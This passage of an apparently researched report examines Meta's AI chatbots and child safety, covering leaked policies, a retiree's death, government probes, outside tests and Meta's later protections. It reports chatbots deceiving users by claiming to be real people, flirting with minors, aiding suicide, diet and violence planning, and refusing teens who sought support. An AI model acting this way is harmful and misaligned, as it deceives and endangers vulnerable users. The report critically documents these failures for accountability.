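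Shelby Knox of the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, which had run its own test in April, said the documents "confirm our worst fears", according to Common Dreams. In a statement quoted in The Hill's *Meta faces backlash over ‘sensual’ chatbot conversations with children*, she said that an explicit policy was "not an oversight" but a system designed to normalise inappropriate interactions with minors. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media wrote in *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025) that the guidelines codified systems designed to encourage dependency.

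Knox is right that "oversight" is a strange word for something written down and approved. But the document does not provide enough evidence for the second half of her claim. It shows that Meta tolerated romantic conversations between its chatbots and children, perhaps because stricter rules would have made the chatbots less engaging. Zuckerberg had reportedly complained that they were boring. Nothing in the published passages suggests that anyone at Meta wanted to make children comfortable with abuse.

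Senior staff had discussed romance and minors by then. According to a court filing reported by DZRH, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected in January 2024 to offering adult users romantic AI characters that portrayed minors. Stone said the filing cherry-picked documents. Sinha's objection concerned adults talking to childlike characters, not children talking to chatbots, but it makes it harder to believe that nobody senior had considered what the limits were.

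The document records no conversations with real children, so it cannot show how often chatbots did what the rules allowed. Meta could have approved the passages without any chatbot ever acting on them. The April tests partly fill that gap, because they showed that chatbots did start romantic scenes with people who claimed to be minors, though they left open whether Meta objected to this.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

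On the same day, Reuters published a second article, about a man who died on his way to meet one of Meta's AI characters. Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey who had had a stroke in 2017 and recent bouts of confusion. Horwitz reconstructed the case in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (2025), using interviews with Bue's family and the complete transcript of his chats.

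Meta itself had created the character, "Big sis Billie". It was a variant of one of the company's 28 characters from 2023, the one that had used the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner. The chatbot repeatedly told Bue on Facebook Messenger that it was a real woman, and gave him an address in New York and a door code. On the evening of 25 March 2025 he hurried out to catch a train, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

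Meta's complaint that reporters had manipulated the chatbots in the April tests does not apply to Bue's conversation. His first message was the letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the whole transcript is only about a thousand words long. According to Horwitz, Bue never asked for romantic role-play. He told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused, and it kept sending flirtatious messages.

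The chat carried a warning that the messages were AI-generated and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the character's name in small type, next to a blue tick like those Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. The Content Risk Standards did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meeting in person, so this case, unlike the passages on children, is evidence of a gap in the rules.

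The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that tracks harm from AI, classed the death as an AI incident, its term for harm that has already occurred. It explained in *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) that the chatbot's deception "directly led" to Bue's injury and death. "Directly" is a little strong, because the immediate cause was a fall in the dark, and Horwitz told Hendrix that a lot of bad luck was involved. But Bue would not have been running for that train without the chatbot's invitation.

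He was 76, so his death is not evidence of how chatbots affect children, and a perfect age check would not have prevented it. Robert Mahari, of Stanford University's Codex Center, made this point in the reactions that Hendrix collected, and worried that policymakers would concentrate on keeping children out and leave adults with few safeguards. That concern applies to Muse, since an age limit of 18 would not protect a confused adult like him.

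Horwitz's article also reports criticism of where Meta put the chatbots. Alison Lee, a former researcher in the company's Responsible AI division, said that placing them among private messages, where people expect to hear from friends, made them seem more human. Billie's messages to Bue appeared in the same inbox as those from his family and his friends in Thailand. Muse users can also reach their agent through WhatsApp, although an assistant they set up and named themselves should be harder to mistake for a real person.

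Four months after Bue's death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta characters. They still flirted, claimed to be real and proposed meetings. Billie suggested a date at an actual rooftop bar in Manhattan.

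## August and September 2025: investigations and outside tests

On 15 August 2025, the day after Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the company. State attorneys general, other senators and a federal regulator followed within four weeks. In those weeks Common Sense Media and Reuters also published new tests, and criticism of Meta AI expanded from sexual conversation to include how it treated teenagers in a mental health crisis.

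### Hawley's investigation

Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg as chair of the Senate's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. He said the subcommittee would examine whether Meta's AI products enabled "exploitation, deception, or other criminal harms to children" and whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards.

He wanted the records by 19 September. They included drafts of the Content Risk Standards, safety reviews, incident logs, Meta's statements to regulators and app stores about protecting minors, and documents about the deletion of the passages on children. He also asked what Meta does when it does not know a user's age. An answer would also help in judging Muse's age limit. Meta declined to comment on the letter, according to Dawn (2025).

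A company does not have to hand anything over in response to a letter from a subcommittee chairman, but the letter can lead to a subpoena, which is binding. Hawley also told Meta to preserve relevant emails, text messages and personal devices that staff used for work, so any later deletion would be hard to explain.

Zuckerberg turned down an invitation to testify at the subcommittee's hearing on 16 September, where three parents described harm that chatbots had done to their children. Two days later Senator Josh Hawley extended the investigation to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, and set a new deadline of 17 October, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). He sent all five companies the same letter, telling each that its products were responsible for grave harm to children. He did not identify which products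 the three families' children had used, so the letter is weak evidence about Meta specifically.

It is unclear how much Meta then produced. Werner (2025) wrote in *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta's AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, a post on the blog of the auditing firm BABL AI, that by November Meta had handed over some documents but missed the deadline for full compliance, and that Hawley had raised the possibility of subpoenas. Werner gives no source for these claims.

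In March 2026 Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained that Meta had not fully answered five letters from 2025, on matters such as advertising aimed at teenagers' emotions. Hawley's chatbot request was not among them, perhaps because Meta had satisfied him or because he was pursuing it separately. He does not appear to have published any findings about Meta's chatbots by December 2026. In April 2026 the full Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service.

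### Warnings from the states

On 15 August, Brazilian authorities gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas. On 18 August, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, who enforces the state's consumer protection law and can sue companies that deceive customers, began investigating Meta's AI Studio and the rival service Character.AI. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that he was examining whether they had broken state privacy law and misled children with chatbots that posed as mental health services.

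On 25 August, 44 attorneys general sent a joint letter to the AI industry through the National Association of Attorneys General. The association lists signatories from 42 states and two territories, led by Tennessee, Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina. Texas did not sign, nor did Montana, which would lead the multi-state probe into Muse in 2026.

The letter went to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the Reuters report. But the attorneys general singled out Meta, calling its policies "an instructive opportunity" to convey their concerns, according to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*. They asked the companies to adopt guardrails against sexualising children and warned that they would hold accountable any company that knowingly harmed children. They also admitted that governments had been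 too slow to deal with social media.

Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, said that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but that it is another matter when the people running a company adopt guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming". The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) overstates the rules in saying that Meta approved "sexualized roleplay" with children as young as eight. The published passages of the rules permitted romantic conversation but banned descriptions of sexual actions.

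The attorneys general announced no enforcement action and demanded no documents, and the companies did not have to reply. The letter may matter more as notice, because a company that received it will struggle to argue later that it did not know of the risk.

### Common Sense Media's tests of Meta AI

On 28 August, Common Sense Media published a risk assessment of Meta AI that covered many more subjects than the Journal's tests had. The testers used accounts that listed teenage ages and talked to the plain assistant and the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app. They followed a standard plan for sensitive subjects, including self-harm, eating disorders, drugs, sexual content and hate speech. In his statement to Hawley's hearing, *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Torney said the nonprofit did its chatbot testing with Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at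 Stanford Medicine.

The worst results concerned suicide and self-harm. Meta AI sometimes offered no safety message or crisis helpline, even when testers said they were harming themselves. In other conversations, it took part in planning a suicide and asked one user about dying by suicide together, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1200*.

Meta AI helped plan an extreme diet and exercise regime, and an AI character gave weight-loss advice to a user who claimed to be dangerously underweight. Meta AI also recommended weight-loss influencers to accounts that showed signs of an eating disorder.

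Meta AI keeps a list of facts about each user for later conversations. One tester's list recorded her falling weight and her hunger but left out that she loved her sister and liked history lessons. The chatbot then brought up the harmful details each time she used the account. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* exaggerates when it describes this memory as fixated on the most dangerous parts of the conversation, since the same list included her hair colour and her wish for new clothes. The failure is still serious, because software that stores a user's weight goals should be able to detect when they are dangerous. Muse also stores what its users mention, so the same failure could harm adults with eating disorders.

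Meta AI did better on sexual content. Its filtering for teenage accounts had improved greatly since Meta's changes that spring, though explicit role-play still sometimes got through. Meta AI also missed a tester's description of grooming by a teacher, which lacked the explicit language that usually triggers a filter. These tests provide an independent check on the spring changes, which ParentsTogether Action's conversation could not do because it was undated.

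Common Sense Media does not give the exact ages on the accounts, the number of conversations or the share that went wrong, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from its claim that the safety systems "regularly fail." The AI Incident Database notes that the tests did not record harm to an actual teenager. Some of the examples are also weak evidence. Meta AI agreed that a tester should eat a delicious-looking flower, and it suggested up to ten energy drinks for a night of studying. The nonprofit presents both as advice that could cause serious injury or death, but both exchanges read as jokes. The self-harm results are much stronger evidence, because a teenager in trouble might well tell a chatbot so directly.

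The nonprofit rated the risk to teenagers "unacceptable" and recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI in any form until Meta rebuilt it. It also asked Meta to replace keyword filters with ones that account for context, and to have people review sensitive conversations. A petition to Meta followed.

Within a week, Meta said it was adjusting how its chatbots respond to teenagers who ask about suicide or show signs of distress, AP (2025) reported on 2 September. OpenAI, which the assessment did not cover, announced similar changes. Meta's announcement did not address the recommendation to remove teenagers from its chatbots altogether.

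That November, Common Sense Media (2025) tested Meta AI again, along with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All four had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but they still consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions in teenagers. Meta's main competitors shared this failing by then, so it is a poor reason to single out Meta.

### From sexual content to crisis advice

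Sexual role-play and crisis advice need different safeguards. A chatbot can stop sexual role-play by refusing to continue, and a filter for explicit words will catch much of it. But a refusal can make things worse for a teenager who has just mentioned suicide. Common Sense Media found that Meta AI often answered requests for support with "Sorry, I can't help", yet went along with talk of dangerous behaviour. A safe chatbot would have to detect danger, sometimes without an obvious keyword, and keep talking long enough to direct the user to a person who can help.

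Because of the crisis findings, Common Sense Media objected to the whole product, including the plain assistant. Meta could respond to the April reports by restricting role-play and AI characters while still offering teenagers Meta AI for homework, but a teenager can also mention self-harm while using the assistant for a history essay.

Parents may not be able to step in. Torney told the senators that about seven in ten teenagers used AI chatbots, but only 37 percent of their parents knew. According to the assessment, parents had no way at the time to monitor or block conversations with Meta AI.

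### Chatbots that imitated celebrities

At the end of August, Jeff Horwitz reported in Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* that Meta's platforms carried dozens of flirtatious chatbots imitating stars without their permission. Over several weeks of testing, the chatbots often insisted they were the real stars and routinely made sexual advances.

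One chatbot imitated a 16-year-old film actor. When asked for a picture of him at the beach, it produced a lifelike shirtless image. The minor was the person the chatbot imitated, so checking the user's age would not have protected him.

Users had made many of the chatbots with AI Studio, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two of Taylor Swift. According to figures on Meta's platforms, people had interacted with that employee's chatbots more than 10 million times. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the employee had created them for product testing. Testing seems unlikely to account for that total, even if one long conversation counts as many interactions.

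Stone said Meta's tools should not have made any pictures of child celebrities or intimate pictures of adults. He attributed the pictures of women in lingerie to Meta's failure to enforce its own policies. He defended celebrity characters that carried a parody label, but Reuters found some that had no label. Meta deleted about a dozen of the chatbots shortly before the article appeared.

### Markey's second letter

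On 8 September, two years after his first letter, Senator Markey wrote to Zuckerberg asking Meta to stop giving minors access to its chatbots until it could show that the chatbots would not put children's privacy and safety at risk. He also requested a copy of the Content Risk Standards, any research on how chatbots affect young users, and a promise not to train on those users' data. He set a deadline of 29 September, but as a single senator in the minority party he could not compel an answer.

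Zuckerberg had said on a podcast that spring that people without a therapist would have an AI. Markey replied that no legitimate therapist would treat a client's personal information the way Meta treated teenagers' conversations, which it used to train its models.

He also wrote that, of the 72 percent of teenagers who had tried a companion chatbot, 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. That would be about 37 percent of all teenagers. But in a letter to Zuckerberg on 19 August, members of the U.S. Senate (2025) put regular use at over half of all American teenagers. If both letters relied on the same survey, one of them has the wrong denominator.

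Meta did not grant Markey's main request, and teenagers kept their access to Meta AI.

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, announced orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta (which owns Instagram), OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require companies to supply information for a study that has no specific law enforcement purpose. An order therefore does not mean the agency suspects the recipient of breaking the law. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to respond and required one of its officials to swear to the answers.

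The FTC asked how each company had decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations with minors, and how common such conversations were in each age group. Meta's answer should show how it arrived at figures like its 0.02 percent. The agency also asked how many minutes a day people in each age group, including the heaviest users, spent with companion chatbots. It requested all rules on chatbot output, regardless of date, so Meta should have had to hand over the Content Risk Standards.

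The order also covered companion products that companies were still developing. Whether it covered Muse depends on how far Meta had developed it by then and whether an agent that runs errands counts as a companion.

The public may never see Meta's answers, because the FTC reports confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. The three commissioners approved the orders unanimously. Commissioner Mark Meador cited the Reuters report on Meta's rules in a separate statement. He wrote that the FTC "should not hesitate to act" if later enforcement inquiries showed that a company had broken the law.

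The FTC's study was still unfinished in December 2026. When it began, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that such reports often take years. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex in June 2026 that they usually take about five years but that he expected to publish this one sometime in 2027. He said that the companies were cooperating and that he wanted to understand the market before taking enforcement action. He had kept the list of companies short because he did not want the report to describe an industry that had since changed. Meta has already replaced its Llama models and launched Muse since the study began.

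### Documents, product changes or a ban

The critics wanted different things from Meta, and their legal powers differed even more.

| Who | Documents or data | Product changes | End to minors' access | Power over Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley | Yes | No | No | Possible subpoena |
| 44 attorneys general | No | Yes, guardrails | No | Lawsuits under state law |
| Common Sense Media | No | Yes, a complete rebuild | Yes, until the rebuild | None |
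| Markey | Yes | Yes, no training on young users' data | Yes, until Meta shows the chatbots are safe | None |
| FTC | Yes | No | No | Binding orders for information |

Common Sense Media and Markey wanted Meta to bar minors from its chatbots, but neither could force it to. Hawley's subcommittee and the FTC had ways to compel the company, but they asked only for information. That was a reasonable start, because nobody outside Meta knew how often its chatbots failed real teenagers, but it was slow. When Meta launched Muse in September 2026, the FTC had not reported and Hawley had apparently published nothing on Meta's chatbots, so campaigners still depended on leaks, court filings and tests by journalists and nonprofits.

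## August 2025 to 2026: the protections Meta introduced for teenagers

Meta announced a second round of changes to its chatbots on 29 August 2025, two weeks after Reuters published the internal rules and one day after Common Sense Media published its assessment. The new changes covered romance and self-harm as well as sexual role-play, which the spring changes had dealt with. Early in 2026, Meta blocked teenagers from using AI characters entirely.

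### The retraining of August 2025

Zeff (2025), in *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*, reported that Meta would train its chatbots to stop engaging with teenagers on self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and potentially inappropriate romance. A spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, acknowledged that the chatbots could previously discuss all of these topics with teenagers in ways Meta had considered appropriate. Two weeks earlier, Meta had said it should never have allowed the conversations described in the leaked passages. Otway may have meant milder conversations than those, but her account makes it harder to dismiss the passages on romance as notes that did not reflect Meta's policy.

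Under the new training, the chatbots would direct teenagers to expert resources. Meta also limited teenagers to a small group of AI characters about education and creativity and blocked their access to personas such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl," according to The Decoder (2025).

Engadget's *Meta is re-training its AI so it won't discuss self-harm* reported that the changes would reach all teenagers using Meta AI in English-speaking countries over the following few weeks. Meta had not yet promised any changes for teenagers in Brazil, where the authorities had demanded action on sexual chatbots two weeks earlier. Meta described the measures as interim and said more lasting ones would follow.

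Retraining Meta AI not to engage with talk of suicide also risked making it refuse requests for support even more often. Common Sense Media had found that it already often met such requests with a flat refusal. Meta did not publish the details that determine whether a teenager gets a helpline number and a kind word or only a refusal.

### New guidelines for contractors

In September 2025 Business Insider obtained the guidelines that Meta's contractors were using to train the chatbots, and published an excerpt. The excerpt bars romantic role-play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*. It also bars advice to minors about romantic or intimate physical contact, and anything that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. Chatbots may still discuss abuse, which matters to a child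 trying to describe what an adult has done.

The excerpt provides some of the information Meta withheld in August, when it declined to release its updated standards. Reviewers now had to mark down a chatbot that agreed to play a 14-year-old's boyfriend. The new rule is much easier to apply than the old one, which required reviewers to distinguish sensual scenes from sexual ones.

The ban on playing a minor also protects children by restricting what adult users can do. State attorneys general had worried in May that adults could practise grooming on childlike characters. A chatbot that follows the ban would refuse to play one, whatever the age on the account.

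If read literally, the ban on advice about intimate contact would also stop a chatbot from helping a 16-year-old who asks how to turn down a kiss. Meta may have made exceptions elsewhere in the guidelines. If it did not, some teenagers will take such questions to a chatbot with weaker protections.

### The film-rating standard

On 14 October 2025 Meta placed all Teen Accounts, the restricted accounts Instagram had introduced a year earlier for users under 18, in a "13+" setting by default. Meta first described the setting as PG-13, the American film rating that warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. Teenagers cannot leave the setting without a parent's permission. According to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), the same standard applies to chatbots, whose replies should not "feel out of place" in a film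 for that age.

The rollout began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to finish it there by the end of the year. Meta's *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026) announced the expansion to other countries in April, so teenagers in those countries waited at least six months for the new standard. In June, Meta (2026) said the setting was also going worldwide on Facebook and Messenger.

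After an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the trade body behind the American film ratings, Meta removed "PG-13" from its announcement but kept the policies. The revised post says that the association has neither rated nor approved anything on Instagram.

A film rating is an odd model for a chatbot because raters watch a finished film, whereas a chatbot writes its replies during the conversation, so nobody can rate them beforehand. Many films for 13-year-olds contain a love story, but a teenager watching two actors kiss is different from a chatbot calling her its girlfriend, which the film standard alone would not clearly forbid. Meta needed a separate rule, and in July 2026 it wrote that it trains Meta AI not to have sexual or romantic conversations with teenagers in the 13+ setting or give them recipes for alcoholic drinks.

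Meta supported the standard with surveys of parents. In one it commissioned from the polling firm Ipsos, 95 percent of American parents of teenagers thought the new settings would be helpful, a measure of what parents expected. In another, parents in the United States and Britain reviewed posts that Instagram had recommended to teenagers, and most parents found fewer than 2 percent of the posts inappropriate. Meta published no similar figure for chatbot replies, which are harder to sample because they are private.

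Parents who find the 13+ setting too permissive can choose a stricter one called Limited Content. Meta announced the setting in October 2025, but it did not affect conversations with Meta AI until July 2026.

### Parental controls that never arrived

Three days after Meta announced the film standard, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced parental controls over AI characters in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*. Mosseri runs Instagram, and Wang leads Meta's AI work. Parents would be able to turn off their teenager's private chats with AI characters, block individual characters, and see which topics came up in the chats. The controls would start on Instagram early in 2026, in English, in the same four countries.

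AI characters would stay on unless a parent turned them off, and parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI. Parents could already see whether a teenager was chatting with AI characters and limit total time in the app to as little as 15 minutes a day. A parent who objected to Meta AI but not to Instagram could do little more than limit time on both.

Josh Golin, the executive director of Fairplay, had already dismissed that week's film-rating announcement. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that Meta wanted to forestall legislation and reassure parents. Meta probably did have both motives, but a company with those motives can still produce something useful.

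On 23 January 2026, Meta added a notice to its October post saying that teenagers worldwide would lose access to AI characters in the coming weeks, until a new version was ready. This covered anyone whose account listed a teenage birthday and anyone Meta's software identified as a likely teenager. Closing the feature to everyone under 18 protects them far better than Meta's earlier plan for a switch that parents had to find.

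Meta said it paused teenagers' access because it was building a better version of the characters. Diallo (2026) reported in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* that the version for teenagers would stick to topics like education, sport and hobbies. But Mosseri and Wang had written in October that teenagers could already reach only characters about education, sports and hobbies, "not romance". If that limit worked, it is hard to see why Meta withdrew the characters before it had replacements. Perhaps the limit did not always work, or Meta had other reasons to withdraw them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) noted that the pause came a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children.

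The blocking controls had still not appeared in April, and they would have had nothing to block because the characters were gone. TechCrunch's *Meta will now allow parents to see the topics their child discussed* described them that month as tools that "would have" let parents disable characters.

### Topic summaries and self-harm alerts

Meta did deliver the third feature it promised in October 2025, a view of what teenagers discuss with Meta AI. From April 2026, parents who supervise a Teen Account could open an Insights tab listing the subjects their child had raised in the previous seven days. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) gives headings such as School, Travel, and Health and Wellbeing. Parents can tap Health and Wellbeing to see whether the subject was fitness, physical health or mental health, but they cannot read the conversation.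 The tab also covers questions that Meta AI declined to answer.

It began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil, with other countries to follow within weeks. It covered Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. Meta did not list WhatsApp, where teenagers can also use Meta AI.

A summary at this level protects a teenager's privacy, and some teenagers would stop asking about their health if a parent could read every word. It is also very coarse. "Mental health" could refer to an essay on Freud or a suicide plan, and a parent has to ask the teenager which.

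In July, Meta added alerts for supervising parents whose teenagers refer to hurting themselves, even subtly, in chats with Meta AI. *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (Meta, 2026) describes how a separate AI system flags these chats and a person at Meta reviews each one before the company alerts the parent. Meta sends the alert even in ambiguous cases, which will frighten some parents for no reason, but a missed warning is much worse. The alerts began on Instagram in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta promised to extend them worldwide by the end of 2026.

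Neither the summaries nor the alerts reach parents who have not set up supervision. Meta says that the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, but it gives no total, so the number may still be small. An alert could also harm a teenager whose parent is the cause of the distress, and Meta's post does not discuss such cases.

Meta also asked more than 75 clinicians specialising in teenagers' mental health to review Meta AI's responses to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. It is using their comments to make Meta AI acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation "too abruptly". Common Sense Media had complained about similar problems eleven months earlier.

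The standalone Meta AI app was the last to get these protections. In October 2026 Meta extended supervision to it, along with the 13+ default and the choice of Limited Content, as Hutchinson reported. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) described the tools as global. For the six months before the extension, a teenager could have avoided the Insights tab by opening the Meta AI app instead of Instagram.

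### Teenagers' access in December 2026

Meta AI is open to teenagers from the age of 13. By default it follows the 13+ standard, and Meta trains it to refuse sexual and romantic conversations with teenagers. Parents who use supervision can tighten the setting and see the topics their teenagers discuss with Meta AI.

Teenagers cannot use Meta's AI characters anywhere, and Meta does not appear to have brought the characters back for them in any form. A mid-2026 article in The Decoder described teenagers' access as shut down, and Meta's announcements in July and October dealt only with Meta AI. Meta still calls the change a pause, so it could restore access without breaking a promise.

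### Why an adult birthday defeats several protections at once

These measures work in four ways. One is training, which gives the model a strong tendency to avoid certain replies. A long or unusual conversation can sometimes overcome that tendency, but a trained model can respond to everything in the conversation, including a remark about ninth grade from someone whose account says she is an adult.

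A filter is software, separate from the model, that checks messages and replies and blocks any that look dangerous. It can stop a bad reply that the model wrote despite its training. It catches only what its makers prepared it for, which is why a description of grooming without explicit words got past Meta's filter in Common Sense Media's tests. The system behind the July alerts is similar, but it passes the conversation to a human reviewer.

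An age restriction stops teenagers from opening a chatbot character at all, so they cannot prompt it into flirting with them. The restriction fails completely if Meta has a teenager's age wrong, and false ages are common. According to The Decoder, the British organisation Internet Matters found that 58 percent of children aged 9 to 12 said they used chatbots despite a minimum age of 13.

A parental switch leaves the decision to someone who knows the child. It lets families make different choices about what a 14-year-old should see, but it protects only children whose parents know about it and use it.

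Most of Meta's protections depend on the user's age, so a false birth date can make several of them fail at once. For example, a 15-year-old girl who joined Instagram at ten by claiming to be 13 now has an account that lists her as 18. The table compares her position with that of a 15-year-old who gave her real birth date.

| Protection | Real birthday | Adult birthday, Meta suspects nothing | Adult birthday, Meta suspects she is a teenager |
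|---|---|---|---|
| Training against romance with minors | Yes | Only if the model reacts to what she writes | Yes |
| 13+ standard for replies | Yes | No | Yes, at least in part |
| No access to AI characters | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ban on chatbots playing minors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Topic summaries and self-harm alerts | If a parent supervises | No | Possibly, if a parent supervises |

If Meta does not suspect that she is a minor, she can open AI Studio and talk to characters that users made for adults. Her mother cannot see the topics she discusses, because the Insights tab works only for Teen Accounts. The ban on chatbots that play minors still applies, though it does little for her, and the model may be more cautious if she mentions her age. Meta's planned link to the emergency services would also cover her, since the company intends it for adults as well as teenagers.

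The other protections depend on Meta detecting a user's age. Its software looks through profiles for clues such as birthday greetings and mentions of school grades. In a June 2026 post, Meta said it was adding visual analysis, which estimates age from cues such as height and bone structure in photos and videos. The company says this is not facial recognition, because it does not identify the person. The post is mainly about finding and removing "underage accounts", which suggests a search for children under 13. The software also needs to move 15-year-olds into Teen Accounts, and they are harder to tell from adults than younger children are.

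Meta's software will probably identify a girl as a teenager if her friends congratulate her on turning 15. A girl who posts nothing and uses Instagram mainly to talk to a chatbot leaves far fewer clues to her age, though she may need the protection most. Meta has not said in any of its announcements what share of such accounts the software finds.

Even users whom Meta suspected of being teenagers may have had incomplete protection at first. Meta said in an October 2025 post that they would get "certain content protections", with more to come. The January pause was clearer because it covered suspected teenagers from the start.

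### Tests of Meta AI after the changes

Common Sense Media's second round of tests, in November 2025, is the best evidence that the retraining had an effect. The testers used teen accounts, with parental controls turned on where possible, and sent thousands of queries to Meta AI and three competing chatbots, according to Briefly's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*. Meta AI had improved at responding to explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, which is consistent with the retraining, but its competitors had improved too, so Meta's changes may have been part of a wider trend. The nonprofit still called all four chatbots "fundamentally unsafe" for young people with mental health conditions.

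Meta did much worse in another test, in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN examined whether chatbots would help a teenager plan violence. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported the results, which came out on 11 March 2026. The researchers set up accounts for two 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland. They tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of places of worship, and collected 720 responses. Meta AI and the AI search service Perplexity gave help in nearly every interaction.

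The researchers ran the test in November and December 2025, after Meta had begun to apply the film standard in the United States but months before it reached Ireland. Meta AI failed almost completely, so the American account must have done badly too. That account may not have had the new setting yet, because the rollout was gradual, but Meta's older rules should still have stopped a chatbot from helping a 13-year-old plan a shooting. The August retraining did not cover violence, and training a model to refuse romance with a child does not automatically train it to refuse to help a child plan an attack.

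Anthropic's Claude consistently refused to help, so refusal was possible. Meta told CNN that it had put in place an unspecified "fix", according to *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*, a copy of an article from The Verge. The results describe Meta AI before that fix and before Meta released Muse Spark in April, so they are weak evidence about the chatbot that teenagers use now.

Both tests used accounts that identified the user as young, which is when Meta's protections are most likely to work. Neither test covered a girl whose account lists an adult birth date.

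### Audits of Instagram's safety tools

Researchers have tested Meta's other protections for teenagers more thoroughly than they have tested its chatbots. The best-known review is *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, which Fairplay and other groups published on 24 September 2025. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, tested Instagram's safety tools with test accounts in March 2025. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group based at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with him in June and July to verify the results.

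Meta's website listed 53 safety tools, and the reviewers tested 47 and rated each red, yellow or green. Fairplay (2025) reported that 64 percent (30 tools) were ineffective and 17 percent (eight tools) worked as Meta described. The other nine were in between. Adults could easily message teenagers who did not follow them, although Teen Accounts are supposed to block this, according to the Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*. Instagram blocked searches such as "I want to starve myself" but then recommended ways around the block.

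Meta called the findings "dangerously speculative" and said that its tools reduce unwanted contact and exposure to harmful content, according to the San Antonio Observer. "Speculative" is a poor description, because anyone with a spare phone could repeat the test. A stronger objection is that a percentage of tools counts a small reminder the same as a block on messages from strangers, so it does not measure how safe a teenager is. The publishers also had a policy goal, since they used the report to call on Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act.

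A larger audit followed in June 2026. Researchers at the same two universities, supported by the nonprofit Heat Initiative, tested 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube between December 2025 and June 2026. They created accounts for children and adults and tried three situations: a child using the app normally, a teenager trying to get around a protection, and an adult with bad intentions. The researchers counted 51 features that failed, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* reported that at least half of the features tested on each platform failed.

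The researchers also failed working tools if they were so deep in the settings that a child was unlikely to find them, so not all 51 failures were broken features. That standard is fair for tools that children have to turn on themselves.

In October 2025, Meta said it was working to keep search terms blocked even if a teenager misspelled them. The auditors found that small changes such as "eating disorser" still got around the block on Instagram, according to The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The Times repeated many of the audit's tests and got the same results.

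A Meta spokesperson told Engadget that the study made vague claims and, in most cases, misrepresented the features or gave no evidence. Press coverage contained at least one error that made Meta look worse. Engadget had to withdraw its statement that an Instagram feature failed to keep adults away from teenagers, because the study had found that the feature worked.

The published results of both audits cover searches, messages and time limits, so they are only indirect evidence about Meta AI. Still, they are a good reason to want a test of any protection Meta announces before believing that it works. The self-harm alerts, for instance, may be excellent, but the only evidence so far is Meta's description of them.

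### What prompted the changes

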